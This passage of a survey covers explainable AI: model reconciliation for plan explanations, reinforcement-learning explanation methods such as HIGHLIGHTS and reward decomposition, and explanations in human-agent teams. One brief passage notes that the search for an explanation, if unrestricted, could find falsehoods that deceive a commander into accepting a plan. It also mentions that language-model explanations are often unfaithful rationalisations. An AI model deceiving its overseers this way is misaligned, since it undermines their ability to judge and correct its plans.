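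### Wording by language models

Language models can now produce fluent English, which was difficult to produce with dictionaries and templates. *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)* (2026) describes their explanations as routinely unfaithful rationalisations. The theory instead derives each explanation from an explicit causal model, using a small set of first-order rules to put causes and effects into words.

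In AXIS, a system by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), a language model queries a driving simulator over several rounds before writing an explanation. It uses commands such as "whatif" and "remove" to find out what would have happened in other circumstances. In ten driving scenarios, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five language models tested. For four of them, it also made predictions of the vehicle's goal 23% more accurate, while predictions of its actions were about as accurate as with the other methods. Another language model evaluated the explanations, so these figures do not show how well people would understand them.

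## Explaining a plan by correcting the listener's model

In Dennis and Oren's dialogues, the rover and the person had to question each other to find out where their accounts differed. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) instead gave the agent an estimate of the person's beliefs in advance, so it could calculate which beliefs to correct.

Earlier planning programs mostly explained a plan in terms of their own model of the task. Chakraborti and colleagues called this a soliloquy, which might satisfy the program's developer but few other people. They argued that a plan puzzles people because their model of the task differs from the agent's. Someone with the same model and equal planning ability would see that no better plan existed and would need no explanation. An explanation should therefore change the listener's model, a process they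 called model reconciliation.

### Two models of one task

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, effects, and preconditions that must hold before the agent can perform it. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less. A model is a full description of such a problem.

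Model reconciliation compares the agent's model, M_R, with the person's idea of that model, M_H. The two can differ in the starting state, the goal, or any action's preconditions, effects or cost. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if π does not work in M, and let C*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. The agent's plan is optimal in M_R, so C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R). The plan puzzles the person if C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H).

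An explanation is a set of changes to the listener's model, M_H, that are all true in the agent's model, M_R. The changes produce an updated model, M′. In the 2017 paper, a set of changes counts as an explanation if it narrows the gap between the cost of the plan π and the lowest possible cost. The explanation is complete if it closes the gap, so that C(π, M′) = C*(M′).

Imagine a robot searching a damaged building for a commander outside, who has a floor plan from before the disaster. The robot takes a route through the courtyard that costs 7, although the commander expected it to use a corridor at a cost of 4. The robot's map differs from the commander's in three ways, which the table tests one at a time:

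| Change to the commander's map | Cheapest route on that map | Is the robot's route optimal there? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor, 4 | No |
| The storeroom door has jammed | Corridor, 4 | No |
| An upstairs office has lost a wall | Corridor, 4 | No |
| Rubble blocks the corridor | Courtyard, 7 | Yes |

A minimal explanation is the smallest complete one. Here, the robot only has to say that rubble blocks the corridor. Reporting all three differences between the maps would also be a complete explanation, but two of them have nothing to do with the route. Reporting only the differences that affect actions in the robot's own plan would not work, because the two maps agree about the courtyard and the rubble is on a route the robot did not take.

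### Searching for the smallest explanation

The search starts from the person's model and makes one change at a time towards the agent's. After each change, a planner finds an optimal plan in the altered model, and the program checks whether the agent's plan is also optimal there. It tries small sets of changes before larger ones, so the first set that succeeds is a minimal explanation. To save time, it begins with changes that affect an action in the agent's plan or the one the person would expect. In the example, it would try the corridor before the storeroom door.

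Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems after randomly deleting parts of the person's model. When the models had ten differences, minimal explanations contained two or three changes in block-stacking problems and one or two in planetary rover problems. In delivery problems with five differences, minimal explanations contained four or five changes, so the method left out at most one difference.

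The search time grew quickly with the number of differences between the models, from 18 seconds for three differences to almost two hours for ten in one block-stacking problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* shows that a yes-or-no version of the problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class thought to be harder than NP. The problem is hard because checking a proposed explanation requires ruling out every better plan.

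A faster version replaces the search for an optimal plan with simpler checks, such as whether the agent's plan works and whether each action contributes something. These checks do not guarantee that the plan is optimal. In two delivery problems, this version returned three changes when a complete explanation needed five.

### When a later fact undoes an explanation

A minimal explanation can fail when the person learns something else, even if what they learn is true. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so to carry a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down.

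The person doesn't know that Fetch must tuck its arm and lower its torso before moving, or that tucking also lowers the torso, so the tuck looks unnecessary. The minimal explanation is that Fetch must tuck its arm before moving. If the person later discovers that Fetch must also lower its torso, the plan will seem to lack a step, because the person still thinks that lowering the torso is a separate action.

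A monotonic explanation is one that no further correction can undo. The smallest one for Fetch has two parts: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso. It does not contain the original minimal explanation, so the robot could not have produced it by adding a sentence. The program finds monotonic explanations by starting from the agent's model and looking for the largest set of differences it can safely leave unmentioned. This took over an hour for one rover problem, compared with 13 seconds for the minimal explanation. The extra computation makes more sense for a robot that will work with the same person for months than for one that answers a single question.

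### Acting as the person expects

An agent can sometimes avoid explaining by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the person. In an early version of this idea, *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) scored plans from 0 to 1 according to how well people could associate the robot's actions with tasks. Later work defined an explicable plan as one whose cost in the person's model is close to the lowest possible in that model. The agent must still be able to carry out the plan, and its cost to the agent may be much higher than that of the agent's best plan.

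Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined the two approaches. Their program chooses a plan π and an explanation E that together minimise

|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)),

where |E| is the number of changes in the explanation, and the bracket gives the extra cost of the plan to the agent. The plan must be optimal in the person's model after the explanation. The designer sets α, the weight of extra cost relative to explanation length.

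In their demonstration, a robot has to photograph part of a damaged building. To explain its lowest-cost route, it must make three corrections to the commander's map, reporting that two passages are open and that the expected one is blocked. If it instead clears rubble from another passage, it needs to report only the blocked one. If clearing the rubble adds 5 to the plan's cost, the first option scores 3 and the second scores 1 + 5α, so the robot clears the rubble when α is below 0.4. A robot with a poor radio link might have a low α. Even the second option needs an explanation, because the commander's expected route is impossible.

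Plans that need less explanation can have much higher costs. In a study using similar maps, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 changes to the person's map. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one change, while plans that needed no explanation had a cost of 16. An explicable plan also leaves the person's mistakes uncorrected, so a commander might later send someone down a corridor that no longer exists.

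### How people gave and used these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation on people in a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first experiment, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's faulty map. Twelve were asked only to show that each route was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also asked to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimal explanations. Participants therefore generally did not shorten their explanations unless asked, though the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

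Participants were told to mark corrections, so the experiment could not show whether people would naturally explain plans this way. Most agreed that the corrections were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient. Some added cost calculations or comparisons with particular alternative routes.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Participants who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. They could also tell when an explanation showed that a route was passable but not that it was optimal.

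The theory was less successful at predicting when people would want an explanation. People asked for one about a third of the time even when the route was optimal on their map. In the final version of the paper, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues report that people also did not ask for one about 40% of the time when the route looked suboptimal on their map. The researchers attribute this mainly to the limits of human reasoning, since the theory assumes that people can find the optimal plan as well as the robot can.

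Most participants said their trust in the robot had grown, but every route they saw was passable, so the experiment did not test whether they would have trusted a faulty robot less. The researchers had also given participants their maps, so the robot had an exact model of what each person believed about the building.

### When the agent does not know the person's model

Outside such an experiment, an agent rarely has this information. The 2017 paper assumed that the agent knew the person's model and that both models were in the same formal language. Chakraborti and colleagues defend the assumption for rescue teams, whose members start with the same blueprint. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects it for robots that help people at home, because it would be too much work for people to describe everything they believe to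 a robot. Such a robot also keeps updating its model from its sensors, which creates new differences between its model and the person's.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, reply that the agent can plan for several possible listeners. It assigns a probability to each uncertain item in the person's model. Three uncertain items give eight possible models, and ten give 1,024. The agent can look for one explanation that works for all of them, or for as much of the total probability as possible. If it is unsure whether the commander knows about the rubble, it can mention the rubble, but this approach may tell people things they already know. The agent can instead ask questions to rule out some models and then give a shorter explanation.

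In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), the agent learns from people's feedback on its actions to predict how an explanation will change their reactions, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the person's model. It needs training data before it can explain anything, and its predictions may be poor for people who think differently from those who gave the feedback. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) keeps a model of the person but represents their beliefs as probabilities. An explanation then has to raise the probability the person assigns to the conclusion, though not necessarily to certainty.

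The 2026 work on assistive robots builds on earlier methods that infer a person's model through dialogue. It reconciles the robot's and the person's beliefs in general, not just their beliefs about whether a plan is optimal. All these replies weaken the original assumption, but the agent still needs some evidence about its listener from earlier feedback, probabilities or questions.

A related assumption is that the agent's own model is right. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot can explain only what it believes, so a robot with a faulty map could persuade the commander to adopt the same error. The search allows only changes that agree with the agent's model. Without that restriction, it could be used to deceive the commander by finding falsehoods that make the plan seem optimal.

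### Questions that a planner should answer

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, started from the questions people ask about plans. They listed six and suggested ways to answer them:

| Question | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Show which later action or goal it supports |
| Why didn't you do something else? | Insert the alternative, plan again from there and compare the results |
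| Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | Score both plans by the measure in question |
| Why can't you do that? | Name the unmet precondition, or prove that the goal would become unreachable |
| Why do I need to replan now? | Name the condition that has changed and the later action that depends on it |
| Why don't I need to replan? | Show that the plan still works despite the unexpected event |

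They demonstrated the second answer with two planetary rovers. A user asks why Rover 1 didn't take a rock sample that Rover 0 had taken. The program forbids Rover 0 from taking it, plans again and finds that the mission would last 63 time units instead of 53. The user then asks why Rover 1 does everything in the new plan. When the program has to include Rover 0, it finds only a plan with more actions and no benefit.

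These results show that the alternatives are worse, but not why. The reasons were in the problem description: Rover 0 could not reach the soil sample, and only Rover 1 had the right camera for the photograph. Model reconciliation could supply such facts, given an estimate of what the user believed. Fox and colleagues' method doesn't need that estimate, but it relies on the user to ask the right question.

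The fifth answer worked well for an underwater vehicle on an inspection mission. At time 215, the vehicle detected that it could not travel directly between two waypoints. Its monitoring program kept a list of the conditions the rest of the plan depended on, so it could immediately report that a journey planned for time 401 had become impossible.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes how to translate questions of the form "why A rather than B?" into constraints for the planner, such as performing an action only within a given period. Users can compare the resulting plan with the original and ask further questions to refine it until they are satisfied with the comparison.

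Many programs answer "why did you do that?" by finding a later action that the first one made possible. Lindner and Olz show in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* how this can go wrong. In their example, a robot serves the only cola in a fridge and then puts in a new one because it has been told to keep the fridge stocked. The fridge holds only one cola, so the robot must serve the first before it can add another. A standard program would wrongly give refilling the fridge as the reason for serving the drink.

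Lindner and Olz instead test whether a fact made the later action necessary. They suppose the fact had been false and check whether the robot could have reached its goal without some of the remaining actions. If the fridge had still contained a cola, the robot would not have had to refill it. The robot can therefore say that it had to refill the fridge because serving the drink emptied it.

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, extend model reconciliation beyond planning by restating it in general logical terms. It can then apply to conclusions other than the claim that a plan is optimal.

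## Explaining policies computed or learned from rewards

Model reconciliation suits an agent that knows what each of its actions will do. Many agents instead face uncertain results and have to weigh one benefit against another. Their designers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- States: the situations the agent can be in.
- Actions: what the agent can do in each state.
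- Transition probabilities: how likely an action is to lead from one state to another.
- Rewards: numbers the agent receives along the way, negative for costs.
- A discount factor, γ, usually just below 1: a reward n steps ahead counts for γⁿ times its full amount.

The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. In each state, an optimal policy chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

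Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel and loses 1 for every minute it takes, with no discounting. The ramp takes four minutes, so its Q-value is 6. The lift takes one minute when it works, for a total reward of 9, but it works only one time in four. Otherwise the robot has to turn back to the ramp and needs nine minutes in total, for a total reward of 1. The lift's Q-value is therefore ¼ × 9 + ¾ × 1 = 3, so the robot takes the ramp.

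A program given the transition probabilities can compute Q-values directly. Without them, an agent can estimate Q-values by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used by Madumal's StarCraft II agent. In Q-learning, a common version, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

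Either way, the robot stores only the numbers 6 and 3. The lift's unreliability and the penalty for taking time both affected these numbers, but nobody can tell from a 3 that the lift is unreliable. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, which makes the policy even harder to read. *Explainable reinforcement learning for broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2023) gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised commentators. David Silver, one of its developers, reportedly had no idea why it had made the move until he examined its calculations.

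### The fewest reasons that prove an action best

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explained an action by how often it would lead to rewarding situations. Their main example was a program that advised computer science students at the University of Waterloo on which two elective courses to take each term. The students had to pass six electives in three terms, covering three subject areas. The probabilities came from the records of 14,000 past students.

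The program first calculates each situation's occupancy frequency, which is the expected number of times the agent will be in that situation, after discounting. It multiplies each frequency by the reward for that situation, and the resulting terms add up to the value of the policy. The program then adds terms, starting with those that contribute most, until the total exceeds the Q-value of every alternative action. The total includes everything left out at the worst possible reward, so nothing omitted could reverse the result.

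For example, suppose the best pair of courses has a value of 10, made up of terms of 7, 2 and 1, and the worst possible reward is 0. If the next-best pair is worth 6, the first term is enough. If the next-best pair is worth 8, the explanation needs the first two terms, which add up to 9.

The explanations produced in practice were similarly short. In the course program, 134 of the 182 recommendations tested needed one term and the other 48 needed two. A second program decided when to prompt people with dementia as they washed their hands, and explained its decisions to their carers. Its explanations could use up to 19 terms but never needed more than six. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was almost as good as the best.

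The program puts each term into one of three sentence templates. One student read that a pair of courses was likely to lead to six completed electives by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". This wording loses information because the program describes a frequency as higher than for any other action only if it is at least twice the next highest, so 0.86 against 0.50 would get the same wording as a tie.

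Khan and colleagues showed each of 37 students three explanations from the program and two from human advisors. In 59% of cases, the students said they understood the program's explanation without further information, and in 71% they said it helped them decide. They initially disagreed with 26 of the program's recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned things the program did not consider, such as a student's interests. The explanation proves that an action is best according to the MDP, which does not help someone who thinks the MDP leaves out something important.

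Many students also asked why the program recommended its action rather than the one they had in mind, so Khan and colleagues added a comparison that gives the same terms for both actions. The method is also limited because it needs the transition probabilities, which many learning agents never have.

### Describing when a robot takes an action

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, presented a program that answers in words the questions people working beside a robot may have about its general behavior, such as when it takes a ramp. The program works for hand-written controllers and for policies learned by reinforcement learning, with or without a neural network.

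The program observes the robot and records its action in each state. People supply a list of yes-or-no descriptions of states, each with an English phrase. The program then looks for a short combination of descriptions that holds in the states where the robot takes the action and fails in the others. The delivery robot's record might look like this:

| Lift | Ramp | Parcel | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
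| Broken | Clear | Heavy | Take the ramp |
| Broken | Clear | Light | Take the ramp |
| Working | Clear | Heavy | Take the lift |
| Working | Clear | Light | Take the lift |
| Broken | Blocked | Heavy | Wait |
| Broken | Blocked | Light | Wait |

The parcel's weight makes no difference, so the program leaves it out. The robot can say that it takes the ramp when the lift is broken and the ramp is clear. If someone asks why it didn't take the ramp on a particular occasion, it can name the condition that wasn't met.

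Hayes and Shah intended such descriptions to help non-experts find faults. If the robot said that it took the ramp whenever the parcel was heavy, a technician would know something was wrong without reading any code. Unlike rationalisation, which imitates the reasons a person might give, the description comes from a record of the robot's behaviour. But it can use only the phrases on the list, and it can mistake a coincidence for a rule. If the lift had broken down only at night while the program was observing, "when it is dark" would fit the record as well as "when the lift is broken", but it would be wrong the first time the lift failed in daylight.

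*Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) describes a way to test such models, which later researchers call policy graphs. Researchers let the model control an agent, and if it performs as well as the original agent, they conclude that the model has captured the behaviour that matters for the task. In tests of cooperation with a simulated human partner, the explanations became less reliable when the state descriptions lacked information needed for cooperating. Equal performance is still weak evidence that both agents act for the same reasons, since a robot that responded to darkness would do as well as one that responded to the lift for as long as the two coincided.

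An observer can also use a policy graph to attribute intentions to an agent that stores none, by inferring them from the agent's behaviour. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, an agent can answer that it intends to deliver soup and list the moves it will make to do so.

### Showing the moments when the choice matters

A description in words requires a suitable vocabulary, but a video does not. Most of what an agent does is dull to watch, however, such as an hour in a traffic jam. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that selects short clips of the states where the agent's choice matters most. It defines the importance of a state as the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values there:

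I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction near the stairs, where its three actions have Q-values of 9, 8.5 and 1. The importance is 9 − 1 = 8, because one action would be a serious mistake. In an empty corridor with Q-values of 5, 4.9 and 4.8, the importance is only 0.2, because the three actions are almost equally good.

In the experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulations and kept the five most important clips. Each clip showed 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important one, so viewers could see what the agent's choice led to. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids filling the summary with nearly identical clips. It compares a new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

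Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents trained for different amounts of time on a version of Pacman. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose which should play for them, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. HIGHLIGHTS multiplied the odds of choosing the better agent by about 12 compared with clips from the start of play, and by 2.4 compared with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when one agent was much better than the other, possibly because the better one took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the original algorithm when the two agents were hardest to tell apart, but not significantly better in the easier comparisons.

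Participants' confidence did not always match their accuracy. In one comparison, HIGHLIGHTS helped them choose better than random clips did, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it has left out.

The robot's summary leaves out routine errors. A mistake that lowers the return by 0.2 in each corridor would never appear in it, although a hundred such mistakes would lower the return by 20, more than a wrong turn at the stairs. The formula also depends on actions that the agent would never take. If the robot in the empty corridor could also ram the wall, with a Q-value of −20, the importance of the corridor would jump from 0.2 to 25. Because the algorithm uses the agent's own Q-values, the summary of a badly trained agent may also miss the situations that people would consider most important. Viewers of a clip can see what the agent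 did but have to guess why.

### Splitting the reward by source

A Q-value combines everything the agent expects to gain and lose. Designers often build a reward by adding up different types, such as a bonus for arriving and a penalty for using fuel. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019), the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type and chooses the action with the highest sum. To explain why it preferred one action to another, the program subtracts their Q-values type by type.

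If the delivery robot had five types of reward, its Q-values of 6 for the ramp and 3 for the lift might break down like this:

| Type of reward | Ramp | Lift | Ramp minus lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering the parcel | 19 | 14 | +5 |
| Avoiding collisions | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Not blocking people's way | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Saving battery power | −7 | −1 | −6 |
| Saving time | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | +3 |

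Five reasons may be too many, so the program shortens the list. The ramp's disadvantages add up to 7. The smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is delivery and collisions, which add up to 9. The program then looks for the disadvantages that made both advantages necessary. Delivery alone would give the ramp an advantage of 5, and the battery disadvantage of 6 outweighs that. The robot can therefore say that the ramp makes delivery more likely and collisions less likely, although it uses more power.

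Juozapaitis and colleagues compare their approach with that of Khan and colleagues, who assume the worst about everything a minimal explanation omits. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the agent's actual predictions of the disadvantages, which gives shorter explanations.

The explanations are accurate only if the agent learns the separate Q-values correctly. An earlier method, HRA, updated the Q-values for each reward type as if the agent would choose all its future actions to maximize that type alone. In a small grid game, an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. The agent's Q-values for gold were calculated as if it could still collect the gold, and those for treasure as if it could still take the treasure, so their sum counted both rewards even though the agent could not get both.

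Juozapaitis and colleagues instead updated the Q-values for every reward type assuming the agent would take the action with the highest total Q-value. They proved that this leads to the correct Q-values for each type when the agent stores them in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but simple networks learned Q-values very close to the true ones in the grid game.

The split exposed two problems in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket. Designers had added shaping rewards, extra rewards that guide the agent during training, such as a reward for slowing down. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the successful agent's choices depended almost entirely on these shaping rewards. In an agent trained with HRA, some predictions for penalties were large positive numbers, although a penalty can never add to the reward. The researchers traced this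 error to the software that adjusted the network during training. A wrong number with a plausible sign would be harder to notice, because the resulting explanation would look normal.

The earlier case studies of reward decomposition were for specialists. In *Integrating Policy Summaries With Reward Decomposition For Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon and colleagues (2023) tested it on ordinary users, in a driving simulation and in Pacman. Participants had to work out the agents' priorities from either HIGHLIGHTS clips or clips of frequent states, with or without the decomposed reward. Both HIGHLIGHTS and reward decomposition helped. Reward decomposition was generally more useful, and HIGHLIGHTS added most when the agents' priorities differed only slightly.

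### Which ideas are still in use

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) lists HIGHLIGHTS and reward decomposition among its main examples of current methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers up to 2024, found 13 that summarise a policy by clips or similar sequences. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends policy summaries to several learning agents. Policy graphs continue Hayes and Shah's approach, and reward decomposition continues the idea of a minimal sufficient explanation.

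The largest group in the survey, with 88 papers, makes the policy itself readable. In 54 of these, the agent learns a readable policy from the start, such as a set of rules. The other 34 fit a readable substitute, most often a decision tree, to an opaque policy. A decision tree selects an action through a series of tests on the state. A substitute has the same weakness as Hayes and Shah's descriptions, since it may match the policy's choices but for different reasons.

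Showing people raw rewards and costs has worked less well. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports that these numbers overwhelmed people when the task was complex. Recent work instead teaches a policy through gradually harder demonstrations and corrects misunderstandings along the way.

Better understanding may not lead to better results straight away. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), experienced gamers played alongside an agent whose policy divided the task into subtasks. Players who received explanations scored 114 points on average, and the others scored 125. Scores rose faster from session to session among players who received explanations, but neither difference was statistically significant, and only 24 people received explanations.

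Rachum and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help someone repair a broken agent. A language model would stand in for the programmer, use one explanation method to look for the fault, and be scored on how well the repaired agent performed. One planned fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 that is five steps away would then count for about 0.02 instead of 9.5, less than a treasure worth 1 on the next step. HIGHLIGHTS could easily miss this fault, because the agent's Q-values would make turning away from the large treasure look unimportant. The researchers have published the test's design but no results.

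## Explanation for teams of people and agents

A firefighter working beside a robot has a few seconds for an explanation, while a programmer repairing a broken agent can spend hours on one. The firefighter also needs to know what the robot will do next more than how its policy works. Researchers who study human-agent teams therefore treat explanation mainly as a means of coordination, and judge it by whether it helps team members fit their actions together.

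Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, build their case for explanation on interdependence, which means that team members rely on one another to complete a task. Singh, Sonenberg and Miller (2016), in *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks*, distinguish four kinds, each needing more coordination than the one before:

| Interdependence | How the work fits together | Example |
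|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Members work without interacting | Two people search separate buildings |
| Sequential | One member has to finish before the next can start | A relay race |
| Reciprocal | Members take turns at parts of the task | A surgical team |
| Team | Members work at the same time and may act jointly | Two people lift a heavy object |

### What team members need to know

One way psychologists have described the knowledge behind good teamwork is as a shared mental model, the team members' common understanding of the task and of one another. It covers how to do the task, how far it has progressed, and what the other members can do, are doing and intend to do. If a fire crew knows that one member is about to open a door, the others can stand clear without an order.

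The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea of transactive memory, in which the members of a team divide knowledge among themselves. Each member knows their own speciality and who knows what. A firefighter does not have to memorise which chemicals a warehouse contains if a robot on the team has the list and the firefighter knows that it does.

Teams need some of each kind of knowledge. Without any shared knowledge they cannot coordinate, but if everyone knows and thinks the same, the team may fall into groupthink and consider only one view of the task. Harbers and colleagues cite a doctoral study in which both kinds of knowledge usually predicted good performance. But some teams with strongly shared models did not perform well, especially if their members were specialised and trusted one another's knowledge. Researchers disagree about how to measure either kind in people. Both are easier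 to measure in agents, because a program can ask each agent the same questions and compare the answers.

Harbers and colleagues argue that both kinds of knowledge matter at least as much when some team members are agents. People and agents differ more in their abilities than people differ from each other, so it makes sense to divide the work and the knowledge. But people initially know less about an agent than about a new human colleague, whose memory and working speed they can roughly guess.

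### Why explanations should help

Harbers and colleagues argue that explanations of an agent's actions, observations and intentions add to the shared mental model, so people can predict what the agent will do and adapt their own plans. They also argue that people will act on an agent's messages only if they trust them, and they expect insight into the agent's reasoning to increase that trust.

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) gives the example of a rescue robot that tells its partner only that the team should search the kitchen. The partner can accept or overrule this suggestion but has to guess the reason for it. If the robot adds that its sensors show two people trapped in the kitchen, the partner can also dispute that reason or weigh it against other information, such as a baby trapped in the basement.

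The second step assumes that the agent's reasoning is sound. An explanation that revealed poor reasoning ought to make people less willing to act on the agent's messages.

### Coactive design and levels of autonomy

An older approach focused on dividing work between people and computers. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked systems by their level of autonomy. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help and the person decides and does everything. At the highest, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

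Matthew Johnson (not the Johnson who developed Debrief), Bradshaw and others objected that such a scale leaves out the coordination between people and machines. Their alternative, coactive design, starts with how team members will depend on one another and derives what each must be able to observe, predict and direct. *Communication in Human-Agent Teams for Tasks with Joint Action* (Li, Sun and Miller, 2016) describes a simulated robot, designed by this method, that had to attach a hose to a spigot. The robot could not recognise the hose, so a person identified it. The robot then positioned the hose while the person directed its arm to the spigot. Control shifted within this one short task, so no single level of autonomy describes it well.

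Li and colleagues also cite a field study that supports the objection. Stubbs and colleagues observed scientists for more than 800 hours as they used a remote robot to look for microorganisms in Chile's Atacama Desert. When the robot received more autonomy, the team became less effective, mostly because the scientists spent time trying to work out why it had made its decisions.

What an agent should explain also depends on its role in the team. Harbers and colleagues distinguish these roles using a classification by Katia Sycara and Michael Lewis. A personal assistant, such as an expert system, advises one person, who wants to know the rules behind the advice and what justifies them. An equal member, such as a virtual firefighter in a training simulation, does a human teammate's job, and people understand it most easily through its goals and intentions. A team assistant helps all the members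 coordinate, but Harbers and colleagues knew of no work on how it should explain itself.

### The BlocksWorld for Teams experiment

Harbers and colleagues tested their argument in BlocksWorld for Teams (BW4T), a simulation in which players collect coloured blocks from a set of rooms and deliver them in a given order as fast as possible. Players carry one block at a time, cannot see each other, and see the blocks in a room only while inside it. Unless players exchange messages, two of them may search the same room or fetch a block of the same colour.

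Sixteen people each played two sessions with an agent as their only teammate, delivering six blocks per session. The agent was a BDI program that cooperated with its partner. If the person announced a plan to check a room, the agent skipped that room, and if the person claimed a block, it went on to the next one in the sequence. The researchers did not tell participants that the agent would cooperate in this way. They warned them that it might search in the wrong places or ignore messages, though it would not lie.

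In both sessions the agent reported what it saw, such as that a room was empty, and what it was doing, such as going to room C1. In one session it also gave the goal of each action, for example that it was going to a room to search for an orange block. The researchers varied which version came first, because participants might do better in their second session after practising in the first. They predicted that teams would finish faster with explanations.

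| Measure | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean completion time | 596 seconds | 593 seconds |
| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Rating of the team's effectiveness (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Participants who found the amount of information just enough | 15 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

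The explanations made no measurable difference to speed (p = 0.95), but players felt they had a better idea of what the agent was doing (p = 0.030), and most preferred the longer messages. The other differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

Harbers and colleagues suggest five reasons why the teams did not get faster:

- Reading the explanations may have cost as much time as they saved.
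- Many participants assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate. They were right, so they had little to learn from its explanations.
- Luck in finding blocks, and confusion between similar colours, may have hidden an effect.
- The task was so simple that people could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions.
- The agent explained only its goals. Explaining its strategy might have been more useful.

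The design of the experiment may be another reason. According to the argument for explanation, people coordinate better when they know an agent's observations, actions and intentions, but participants received the observations and actions in both sessions, so the comparison tested only the benefit of adding a goal to each message. The experiment also did not measure trust, so it could not test the second step of the argument. Harbers and colleagues doubted that more participants would have changed the result, but completion times varied so widely that an experiment with 16 people could easily have failed to detect a gain of half a minute.

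Schadd (2022) later found a similar result with a better measure of understanding, in teams whose members could ask one another to take over tasks. When agents explained their requests and their replies to people's requests, participants formed more accurate mental models of the agents, but the teams did not perform better. Understanding a teammate may be necessary for good coordination, but it improves team performance only if it leads someone to act differently.

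### Which messages help

Li and colleagues thought BW4T needed a harder task, so they added joint action. Blue blocks were heavy, and an agent could carry one out of a room only while a teammate held the door.

They first ran 360 simulations with pairs of artificial agents, comparing teams that shared beliefs, goals, both or neither. Beliefs included where blocks were and which rooms an agent had visited, and goals included which block an agent was about to deliver. Sharing goals saved much more time than sharing beliefs, and sharing both was little better than sharing goals alone. Sharing goals helped mainly by preventing duplicated work. If an agent did not announce that it was bringing the next block, its teammate kept looking for a block of that colour until the first one arrived.

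Twelve people then played three sessions each, with two artificial teammates and an agent that they directed themselves. This agent also filtered the messages they received:

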